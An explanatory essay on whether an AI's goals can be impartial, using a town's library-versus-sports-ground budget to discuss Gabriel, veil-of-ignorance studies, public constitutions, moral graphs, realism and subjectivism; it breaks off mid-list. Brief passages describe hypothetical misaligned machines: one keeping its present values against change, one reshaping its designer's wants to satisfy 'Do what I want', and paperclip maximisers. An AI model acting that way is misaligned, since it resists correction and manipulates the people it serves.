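Readers and players who can't agree on which plan is better may still agree on how to share the money. Suppose they agree that each building gets at least 30, residents vote every year on the other 40, and anyone who objects to a decision can appeal to a panel. Perhaps nobody would have chosen this arrangement on their own, but a reader can accept it because it keeps the library open, and a player because players expect to win most of the votes. The machine works out the details within these terms, and nobody has to compare a reader's pleasure with a player's on a common scale.

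On this view, the machine's goal is an impartial standard if people with different aims all had good reason to accept the way the town chose it. The goal can still rest on people's attitudes, and in any given year it may suit one side better.

### Gabriel's case for fair terms

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an influential argument for this view in 2020. He doubted that researchers could find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because every leading theory either gives answers that seem plainly wrong in some known cases or leaves too much open. Even someone who had found the true theory could not count on persuading everyone else. Gabriel followed Rawls in holding that people who think carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about how to live, so building one doctrine into a powerful machine would impose it on people who reject it. He asked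 instead whether there is a fair way to choose a machine's principles while people still disagree about morality, and he discussed three possible ways.

One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on a principle among people who support it for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate. Some people defend them because they think life is sacred, and others because they see them as a contract between state and citizen. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, rule out certain actions and give little guidance on which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as education give more guidance but have less support. Almost everyone in the town might agree that the machine must not exclude families because of their religion, but that would not settle the division between the library and the sports ground.

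Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expected that people behind the veil would want AI systems to be safe, to avoid actions that benefit nobody and to leave room for human control. He suggested more tentatively that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On the strictest version of this idea, an AI system would not count as aligned until it benefited the worst-off people in the world.

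The remaining way to find terms people could agree on is to combine their views, preferably through discussion and voting on a machine's highest rules. Unlike a thought experiment, a vote can show that people have endorsed a principle, not only that they would have reason to. Gabriel accepted that people might also disagree about which voting method to use, and that this could start a regress.

Gabriel later developed the view with Geoff Keeling. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they criticise two common aims for AI systems: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They think both are incomplete and lack the right kind of justification. Gabriel thinks the right target is a set of principles produced by fair processes, because such principles can meet a standard of public justification.

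In the sports ground example, a helpful machine books the ground for the club every summer evening. Requiring the machine to be harmless as well doesn't settle whether the villagers' lost games count as a harm, or how much they matter. If alignment means treating people's claims fairly, the villagers have a claim to some of the evenings, and a machine that ignores it is misaligned even though its user is delighted.

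### Standards that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to basing the machine's goal on preferences at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences vary with the context. Current training methods also mix up different kinds of judgement. When a program asks a resident which of two plans is better, it records the same click whether she answers as a fan of the football team or as someone trying to be fair to the whole town.

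Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A general assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant, while a narrower system would follow norms specific to its task. In the town, the council's machine might follow the norms of a public official and the club's machine those of an advocate. Neither machine would need a complete account of what is good for the town. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore prefer many systems that follow different standards to one powerful system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

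The proposal has a good precedent in referees and trustees, whose standards people with opposed goals already accept. It is less helpful where a machine's role has no human equivalent. No town clerk has been able to read ten thousand residents' messages before drafting a budget, so the norms for clerks don't cover whether a machine may do so. People would have to write the missing standards, relying mostly on negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their paper as a research agenda and don't claim to have proved any of its theses.

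### Choosing a machine's principles behind a veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, with 2,508 participants in total, that put Rawls's thought experiment into practice. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees, some from much better positions than others. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The participant chose which principle an AI assistant would follow. It would either help the players who were worst off at the start or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who were already doing well. Some participants knew their position when they chose, while others chose behind the veil and learned it afterwards.

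| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written version of the game | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Participants steered a figure through a live game | 891 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 times |
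| 5 | Labels were only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant difference |

Odds differ from shares, so if half of the informed participants had chosen to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 per cent did so behind the veil. The larger studies give better estimates, since the first study's figure of 9.3 could plausibly have been anything from 2.7 to 37.6.

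Weidinger and colleagues then gave people new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The interesting cases are those where the old choice would now disadvantage the participant. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and had since moved to a good position, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the informed group. There was no similar gap for the other principle, which 29 and 33 per cent kept. Part of the gap probably comes from how the groups formed. An informed participant in a bad position had a selfish reason to pick the principle that helped her, and lost that reason when she moved. This fits Rawls's claim that the veil filters out self-interest, but it doesn't show that the veil makes anyone more committed to fairness.

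Participants also explained their choices. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted statistically for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and political orientation for 2.5 per cent at most. This is evidence against the idea that people behind a veil choose only out of caution about risk. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just picked a principle that mentions the "most disadvantaged" may use the word "fair" because of that phrase. Study 5 suggests that wording matters, although it was small and its veil group still mentioned fairness more often.

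Participants chose how the assistant in the game would behave, but only from two options the researchers had written. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues had found support for a mixture, in which everyone gets a guaranteed minimum and the rest goes wherever it produces most. The town's terms include a similar minimum, which participants in the harvesting game could not have chosen. People also didn't all agree behind the veil, so the experiments can't establish a single set of terms that everybody would accept. The researchers told PsyPost that the study covered one very specific use of AI and left open how to run a fair process for choosing values.

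Philosophers have also objected that the veil ignores too much of real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, accepts the criticism but defends the veil as a check on personal bias. In the town, a footballer who imagines not knowing who he is may stop favouring footballers but still never think of the housebound reader, so he also needs to hear from her.

### Asking the public to write the rules

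Some AI companies have asked the public what principles a model should follow. A developer can train a language model with a "constitution", a short list of written principles that a model uses to compare possible answers, and then use those comparisons in further training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans help draft one on Pol.is, a website where participants submit statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic reported that the public's constitution overlapped with its own by about half, and that a model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. Anthropic and its partner edited the statements into principles, and Anthropic still decided what to do with the model.

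The method favours statements that win support from groups who usually disagree. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that such statements are often vague. They cite one that the AI "should always do the right thing" and another that it should not give advice. The town would have the same problem, since readers and players would both vote for "spend the money wisely". Klingefjord and colleagues chose their examples while promoting a rival method, but the weakness is real, because neither side has a reason to vote against a vague statement.

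OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond, compared their judgements with its *Model Spec* and revised some passages. It also decided which of the suggested changes to adopt.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific answers from 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons that rioters used at the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. The procedure had four steps:

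1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account. If a participant offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own.
2. The program turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to that matter to the person for their own sake. For the girl's question, one such item was whether the adviser could help her find people with more life experience.
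3. GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moves from living by one card to living by another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what was important in the old one or balanced it against something else.
4. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that type of situation. They then ranked the values with PageRank, in which a value scores highly if other high-scoring values point to it.

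The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. In a survey, 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser than their own and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent then thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The method scored higher on these questions of legitimacy than two Pol.is exercises that the researchers ran for comparison.

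The researchers also hoped that the method would find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy", the card most common among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one example, and it depends on the researchers' own idea of who counts as experienced, whereas an opponent of abortion might have looked for expertise in a different group.

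The graph contained only one small circle, in which the arrows led back to where they started. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a sign of coherence on divisive subjects. But the graph has 100 arrows, while its 85 values can form 3,570 pairs, so there were few places for a contradiction to appear. The researchers also left out about 4 per cent of conflicts, which they couldn't resolve, and ignored the arrows in the circle. More seriously, they instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging advocacy for the change. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result.

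OpenAI funded the work through a programme on democratic input. At the time of the paper, nobody had trained a model on the graph of values, so the participants had approved it without seeing how a machine would use it.

### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost

Even a perfect procedure might not produce a machine that serves people well. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes three ways, or "axes", in which a system can be misaligned:

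- **Objectives:** its written measure doesn't capture the goal.
- **Information:** people can't see or check what it is doing.
- **Principals:** it serves some of the people whose interests are at stake at the expense of others.

He illustrates them with software that predicts where crime will happen. It is meant to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where the police have been. It sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The residents have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

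Improving one axis can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The town might agree on fair terms and then measure the library's use by visits alone. If it brings the villagers into the negotiations, the goal will be harder to write down. LaCroix therefore replies to Gabriel and Keeling that agreement on a procedure mainly addresses whose interests count. Bad measures and secrecy can remain, and people with more expertise will have more influence over any real procedure.

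He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, enter more settings and affect a greater variety of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a narrow task that people can define precisely. He presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem. He concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what trade-offs that involves. Regulators and liability law can constrain a system's objectives. Audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the set of people who are taken into account.

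LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for a sufficiently complex goal, because designers could use a reliable measure to write a better objective. This seems too strong. Residents who could never write a formula for a good town can still see that a machine has broken the terms by closing the library, and "aligned enough" requires only partial checks like this. LaCroix's questions identify who bears a loss, but not when that loss is acceptable. To decide that, he needs something like the fair terms that Gabriel was looking for.

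### Who takes part and who decides

The villagers had no say in the town's terms. If the residents alone draw up the invitation list, they can agree on an arrangement that is fair among themselves but stops outsiders from using the ground. Existing exercises have similar gaps. Klingefjord and colleagues don't know whether values would converge in the same way in Nigeria or China, and young children can't take part in an interview about their values. Defenders can reply that a procedure may include representatives for absent people, and that outsiders can challenge a list more easily than a formula hidden in a machine. Even so, justifying the list takes more than the agreement of the people already on it.

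Whoever writes the questions also influences the outcome. Participants in the harvesting game could choose between two principles but couldn't propose a third, and GPT-4 wrote the stories for the moral graph. Organisers can reduce this influence by letting participants add options and by testing whether different wording changes the answers.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, doubt that public input can justify contested decisions. In their view, people can have reason to accept a decision they disagree with either because whoever made it probably knows better, as a surgeon does, or because it came from a legitimate political procedure, such as an election. They argue that collecting people's moral judgements provides neither reason.

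The argument that crowds know better relies on a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If three people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better still. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, and larger groups do even worse. Researchers can check whether people are usually right about photographs of faces, but there is no agreed way to check this for a disputed moral question.

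Their political objection applies to the companies' consultations. Unlike voters in an election, the people consulted by Anthropic and OpenAI could only give advice, which the companies were free to ignore. The objection is weaker against a town whose elected council adopts the terms and can change them. Legitimacy may also come in degrees, so a company that consults the public and publishes its reasons for departing from the advice gives people more reason to accept its choices than one that does neither.

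### People who reject the procedure

Some people will refuse to take part or to accept the result. A resident may believe that only her religious tradition has the authority to settle moral questions. Others can foresee what each procedure would decide. If players are 60 per cent of the town, they will favour a majority vote and readers will favour a rule that needs support from both groups, so the dispute about the budget becomes a dispute about procedure.

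Defenders usually reply that the test is what people could accept, so a single refusal doesn't make a standard unfair. But they must then say whose refusals count. Schuster and Kilov limit "reasonable" disagreement to coherent outlooks compatible with liberal values such as tolerance and individual rights. This makes the procedure impartial among people who accept those values, but it excludes objections from those who don't. That may be right, since a family facing exclusion from the library shouldn't have to win over its persecutors. But the view then rests on a moral commitment to treating people as free and equal, which agreement alone can't supply.

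A resident can also object that people aren't bound by a contract they would have signed but didn't. The veil of ignorance can show her a reason for the terms, but that isn't the same as her consenting to them. In Weidinger's second study, about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off abandoned that choice once it began to disadvantage them. These are good reasons to have real votes and a right of appeal alongside the thought experiment. The town can also limit what it imposes on dissenters, for instance by letting them raise their own money for a plan that lost.

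### From general principles to particular cases

Agreement is easiest when principles are general. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what these words mean and how to apply them. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* adds that such guidelines rarely set out the reasoning behind their principles. That makes it hard to tell what a principle requires in cases its drafters didn't foresee.

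This problem could arise in the town within a year. If the library's roof collapses and repairs cost 30, players may say that the repairs use up the library's guaranteed share. Readers may answer that the guarantee was for books and staff. Each side can sincerely claim that the other is breaking the sentence they both accepted.

The moral graph deals with part of this problem by attaching each judgement to a type of situation, though the town would still need a judgement about roofs. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that a form of contractualism centred on impartial deliberation could guide a machine's own moral reasoning. Such a machine might estimate what readers and players would have agreed to if they had thought about the roof in advance. But this would only be a forecast, and the losing side could reasonably ask for a person to review it.

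The appeals panel in the town's terms can do that. Its members will have to judge for themselves what the guarantee was for, but readers and players authorised them to do so before either side knew whose roof would fall in. Gabriel required that people still endorse their principles after seeing them in practice, so the town would also have to let residents reopen the terms if the panel kept ruling for the same side.

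## Whether impartiality needs objective values

The town's terms and its appeals panel depend on treating residents as free and equal, and a resident can ask why they should be treated that way. A moral realist answers that people have equal standing whatever the town thinks. A subjectivist answers that people care about fairness, and that no deeper support exists or is needed. Both want an impartial machine, but they disagree about whether a goal can be impartial if it rests only on attitudes.

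### The case for aiming at what is right

Suppose most of the town wants the library to turn away the newcomer's family. If a goal is right only because people favour it, the family can appeal only to its neighbours' sense of fairness, which the majority may not share. The realist considers such a goal partial because it depends on the attitudes of particular people. On this view, only a standard that holds whatever anyone thinks could give the family and the majority the same reason to accept a goal.

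In a post on Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff leans towards the view that impartiality needs objective values. She argued that people who reject moral realism could align machines only with particular individuals or communities. She also complained that AI researchers use "values" to mean preferences, and held that a machine must understand rights, obligations and permissions, and know when to refuse its user. For example, an assistant that collects a prescription should pay for the medicine, wait its turn and obey the traffic laws, even if stealing would be quicker.

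The pharmacy case shows that a user's preferences need limits, but a subjectivist who cares about queues would also want the machine to wait. One reader of the post suggested giving the machine a large record of past actions that people had judged acceptable or unacceptable, and having it find the closest match. That would handle the pharmacy case without a theory of why queue-jumping is wrong. Realism makes a difference only if the people who supplied the judgements could all be mistaken.

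Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish four kinds of goal that designers might give a machine. Each has a version for the town:

- **Psychological:** what residents want, or would want if they were fully informed.
- **Procedural:** whatever a vote or another agreed procedure selects.
- **Direct normative:** a stated moral rule, such as treating residents equally unless an inequality helps the worst off.
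- **Indirect normative:** whatever the true moral theory would favour, even though nobody can yet say what that is.

A realist who is unsure which moral theory is true has most reason to choose the last kind and let the machine work out which one is. But it is hard to tell the machine where to look. Yudkowsky argued in *Could Anything Be Right?* that a mind with no knowledge of morality would have no reason to think one procedure more likely than another to find it. So a realist's machine also has to start from human judgements. Unlike a subjectivist's machine, it treats them as evidence about what is right, not as what makes things right.

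### Whether a clever machine would become ethical

Some realists hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the moral truth without much help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence, a system far cleverer than any person, could surpass people in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, went further and argued that such a machine might reason its way to ethics even if its makers had asked only for paperclips. His argument has five main steps:

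1. Nobody can write out a complex goal in full. A machine that is supposed to make as many paperclips as possible has to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody is left alive to use.
2. The machine must therefore learn what its goal is. It can't test a final goal against some further goal, because the further goal would then be the final one. But it can make a vague goal more exact by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
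3. Fitting its goals together includes agreeing with its own future self. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Sharon Street pointed out that someone like this would book an operation without proper anaesthetic for a Tuesday, then have to plot against herself, because on the day she would want to cancel.
4. Software can copy itself and exchange memories, so the machine finds no sharp line between its future self and other systems that carry on its goals. Looking back, it finds no sharp line between itself and the designers whose goals it carries on.
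5. The designers' goals merge into other people's in the same way. The machine ends up looking for a goal that fits with everybody's, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gave the conclusion only about a 30 per cent chance, because every step of the argument has to be right. Five independent steps would give roughly that figure if each had a 79 per cent chance of being right. He also conceded that the argument would not apply to a simple goal. If the makers could describe one exact kind of paperclip, down to its alloy and size, the machine would have nothing to interpret.

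The fourth step looks weakest. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led to reproduction, and many of them use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise know exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons. A coherent set of goals also doesn't have to be kind. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

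Even if the argument works, it supports realism less than it seems to. Petersen's machine becomes ethical by reconciling the goals that people and other agents happen to have, and a subjectivist could welcome that. The argument does not show that the machine would correct those goals if they were all mistaken.

The standard objection to any such hope is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a planner can use for any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not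 stay intelligent for long.

David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. A machine might have moral beliefs that motivate it but stronger desires that override them. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them. Some moral realists would call such a machine irrational. Bostrom could accept that description, since the machine would be just as powerful.

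Realists can reply that the thesis isn't evidence against moral truth. It is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones designers are likely to produce. If intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, designers have more reason to put the right goal in at the start. That reply seems correct, but realists who make it have to give up the hope that the machine would find the right goal for itself.

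*Free agents*, a post on an online forum, describes a design meant to preserve that hope. A machine that perfectly obeys "do not harm any human" acts on its designer's understanding of good and bad, whereas a *Free agents* machine would develop its own. It learns a model of the world, gives each possible state a value, and tends to move toward states with higher values. The designer sets the initial values, but the machine can change them by reasoning. This reasoning consists of long sequences of learned "mental actions", such as copying information into a workspace and comparing it with stored data. The machine's makers could restrict it to answering yes or no, so it need not be free to act on its conclusions.

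The author expects moral thinking to appear only in suitable conditions. In a world so simple that reasoning brought no advantage, the machine would never learn to reason and would keep its first values. The author suggests testing language models by having them rate some sentences morally, prompting them to reflect, and then asking for new ratings. The experimenter would also have to show that reasoning caused any change in the ratings. The post includes no experiments, and in a comment added in 2025 the author says that the post's model leaves many details open.

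Two difficulties are more fundamental. First, Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve them. A free agent might therefore decide to keep its values as they are. Second, a change of values is not always an improvement. In one of the post's examples, a believer becomes an atheist and stops valuing prayer, which a religious reader would count as a loss. Calling such a change progress requires a standard that the machine's reasoning does not supply.

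### Values that evolution may have distorted

A realist's machine has to use some human judgements as evidence, so it matters whether those judgements are reliable. Dale and Saad describe a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection helped shape what people value, and it favoured values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were right.

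If this argument defeated every human value, a moral truth might still exist, but nobody would have any idea what it was. Giving the machine the goal of following "the true moral theory" would not help, because choosing that goal is itself a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too. Dale and Saad don't endorse a version this sweeping, and they call this family of arguments extremely controversial.

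Narrower versions may even support impartiality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution gives people reason to doubt selfish values but not universal benevolence. On this reasoning, a resident should distrust her feeling that her own interests matter most and keep her belief that everyone's matter equally. But a value isn't wrong just because it evolved. Dale and Saad also worry that a machine that learned to reject bias against animals because the bias grew out of tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

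Some philosophers, including Street, use debunking arguments against realism. If attitudes make things right, evolution can't have led people's attitudes away from an independent truth, because none exists. For the same reason, nobody worries that evolution has given people false beliefs about table manners. Dale and Saad reply that this position may also be open to debunking, because whether morality depends on attitudes is a question about how things are, and evolution may have distorted people's judgement of it.

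A particular moral belief can also be false by a subjectivist's own standard. Suppose what is right is whatever people would settle on after informed reflection, and someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If reflecting on where that belief came from would lead people to drop it, the belief is false. So subjectivist and objectivist designers both need a machine that can cope with arguments about the origins of moral beliefs, and can't simply tell it to ignore them.

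### The danger of a confident mistake

Philosophers have disagreed about the moral facts for centuries. If the council installs a mistaken theory, the machine will apply the error to everybody, and it may treat objections as further mistakes to correct. Gabriel's objection to imposing a doctrine on people who reject it would apply even to the right theory.

Realists can reply that disagreement doesn't show that there are no moral facts. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, adds that philosophers who dispute the moral facts still largely agree on the method of wide reflective equilibrium. They compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revise whichever fits worse until the whole set is coherent. A machine might do this far better than a person.

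But the method's results depend on what goes into it. Petersen discusses the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia, and invents some scores for the two:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen thinks some weights really would be better for Raiffa than others, and that this is why people agonise over such choices. He may be right, but someone who consistently puts research first and someone who consistently puts culture first can both have coherent views, and the method gives neither a reason to change. He admits that nobody knows what mixture of simple starting values would produce a friendly superintelligence, and that there will probably be only one attempt.

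The harm an error does depends on how the machine acts when it is unsure. Suppose it gives an 80 per cent chance to a moral theory on which closing the sports ground does 10 units of good, and a 20 per cent chance to one on which closing it does 100 units of harm. A machine that follows its most probable theory closes the ground. One that weighs both theories by their probabilities gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 for closing it, and keeps it open. The second rule is safer here, but it assumes that a unit of good means the same in both theories, which is as hard to establish as a common scale for readers' and players' pleasures.

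Dale and Saad conclude that a machine should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a wrong change could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe machine dangerous, while a right change would not be enough to make a dangerous one safe. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their small example, the members are a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. A tester shows them fabricated evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved, then asks them to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament does not act if even one member refuses. Dale and Saad describe this test but don't report running it, and they accept that the design suits neither driving nor combat, where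 inaction can kill.

This caution can also preserve moral mistakes. A machine built in 1750 to resist changes in its values would have kept treating slavery as normal, and a parliament whose members all came from that period might not have outvoted that view. Dale and Saad therefore want human overseers to be able to correct the machine, but this helps only if the overseers' own values improve. A realist can say exactly what would be wrong if those values didn't improve.

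### How a goal can start from attitudes and still be impartial

Subjectivists reply by distinguishing a goal's source from its content. A resident may support a rule only because she cares about fairness, but the rule need not mention or favour her. Three philosophical ideas help to make this distinction precise.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, held that moral judgements are prescriptions rather than reports of fact. They differ from ordinary commands because they are universalisable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one situation must make the same judgement about every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B would like to send A to prison. But if B says he ought to do so, he must accept that C ought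 to send B to prison, which he doesn't want.

This is a stricter test than swapping two residents' names. "Give everything to the library" passes the name test, but a reader who prescribes it must also accept it for the case where she is a player with a player's wishes. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that anyone who fully imagined every position would give equal weight to everybody's preferences. His view therefore has the same difficulty as Harsanyi's in comparing different people's preferences.

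Hare supplied the hardest case, a Nazi so fanatical that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Because the Nazi is consistent, Hare first conceded that logic couldn't refute him, but later argued that the Nazi's preferences would hardly ever outweigh those of his victims. A realist will answer that the Nazi is wrong even if his preferences did outweigh theirs. Universalisability also doesn't constrain a machine that makes no moral judgements, such as one that only makes paperclips, so programmers who want the machine to apply this test would have to build it in.

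In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines people who see at a glance what remainder any group of objects leaves when divided by five, so a pile of 17 looks to them like a pile of 2. The remainder really is 2, and anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken, even though the remainder isn't an extra physical ingredient of the pile. He thinks "right" works in a similar way. The word stands for an enormous calculation that human minds carry out but can't write down, which covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind, so her present values only approximate it.

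Because the calculation is fixed, changing what people want doesn't change what is right. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky applies this to a designer who tries to give a machine the goal "Do what I want." Taken literally, that goal would let the machine alter the designer until he wanted something easy to provide. The town's machine could do the same by persuading residents to stop caring about the library. A fixed standard rules this out, even though human minds picked the standard.

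Critics object that this is still relativism, since each speaker's own values determine which calculation "right" refers to. An alien with other values would follow a different calculation and make no error by its own standard. Yudkowsky has answered that his standard is objective but not universal. For a town, the more pressing problem is whether all its residents follow the same calculation. If readers and players still differ after hearing every argument, there are two fixed standards, and somebody has to choose between them.

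Amartya Sen's "positional objectivity" (1993) concerns a different kind of dependence. The sun and the moon look the same size from the Earth. This observation depends on where the observer is but not on who they are, because anyone in the same place would see the same thing. Sen counts features such as a person's knowledge as part of her position. He thought that some moral evaluations also depend on position. Someone who has caused a death may have to view it differently from a bystander, and the same would apply to anyone else who had caused it.

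This gives the town a useful test. When a wheelchair user says the library is hard to get into, the machine can check whether other people in her position find the same. If they do, her report is more than a personal complaint, even though most residents have never noticed the steps. But a view that everyone in a position shares can also be wrong. Sen observed that people in the Indian state of Kerala reported more illness than people in Bihar, although they lived much longer, because better schooling and medical care had made them better at recognising illness. Similarly, families who have never had a library may not complain about lacking one, so a machine that counted complaints would favour those already well served. The machine has to compare several positions before it can decide, and Sen gives no formula for weighing them.

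### Carlsmith's dilemma

Joe Carlsmith described a dilemma for anyone who wants to help others impartially, and he thought it was hardest for subjectivists. A helper needs some account of what benefits people. She can use her own, such as pleasure or friendship, or she can give people whatever they would want overall, for themselves and for others, if they were well informed and had thought it through.

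Suppose the helper uses her own account of what makes a life go well, which is pleasure. She can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give nine to Sally and none to Bob. She gives them five each because the total is higher. But Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants it for Sally too. Both would still prefer nine for Sally after any amount of reflection, so only the helper prefers the result. Carlsmith would similarly prefer that someone raise humanity's chance of reaching a utopia by 5 per cent, even one he would never see, than send him on a luxury cruise.

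A realist in the helper's place could say that pleasure really is what is good for Sally and Bob, which would make this an ordinary dispute about paternalism. A subjectivist can't appeal to an objective fact about what is good for them. Carlsmith compares her to the American apple planter Johnny Appleseed, giving apple trees to farmers who would rather have cherries. He is imposing his will on the farmers even if they are glad of the trees.

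The alternative is to satisfy everyone's idealised preferences, and Carlsmith finds that this goes wrong in several ways:

- **Whose preferences count:** "Clippy" is an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. If behaving as though one has a goal is enough, an unconscious factory has preferences, and perhaps a thermostat does. If the helper insists on consciousness, she has added a condition of her own.
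- **Numbers:** If enough Clippies existed in distant star systems, the helper should build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, although the Clippies would never find out. If a machine kept producing AI systems with random goals, she would have to keep rearranging the world at random.
- **Minds that don't exist yet:** Clippy might prefer that the helper use the metal for paperclips and never build Clippy at all. If such wishes count, the helper has to consider every possible mind, and every possible goal belongs to one of them.
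- **Cruelty:** Enough sadists who wanted suffering in a patch of desert they would never see could outweigh the victim. Excluding them, as Harsanyi did, brings back the helper's own will.

Carlsmith accepts the first side of the dilemma, and with it some imposing of the helper's will. When he imagines giving up joy and beauty to make whatever office supplies are most in demand, he finds that maximising satisfied preferences is not what he cares about. His actions would then depend on whichever goals happened to exist. He also thinks the first side is less troubling than it appears. Most people want much of what a decent helper offers, she need not force it on anyone who refuses, and she can do much to help people on their own terms. If a boy wants an Xbox and his grandmother would rather give him a wildflower guide, she should strongly favour the Xbox. Trade and cooperation give the helper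 further reasons to respect goals she doesn't share. He calls this his best current guess, and part of him still hopes the realists are right.

If such a helper offers pleasure, knowledge and friendship equally to anyone who wants them, she is impartial between people but not between ideas of a good life. However, Carlsmith's choice is easier to accept for one helper among many than for a single powerful machine. A farmer who wants cherries can go to another helper, but residents can't do that if one machine provides everything.

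### Where the two sides part

Hare asked readers to imagine two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values and one without. He could see no difference between them. J. L. Mackie, who also rejected objective values, replied in *Ethics* (1977) that the worlds would differ, because if objective values existed, people could come to care about something just by finding out how things are.

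This is exactly where the realist and the subjectivist part. Suppose that everyone knows the facts and has fully thought through what they want. The realist says that there may still be something to find out, so the whole town could be wrong. The subjectivist says that only a choice remains. Several decisions about a machine depend on who is right:

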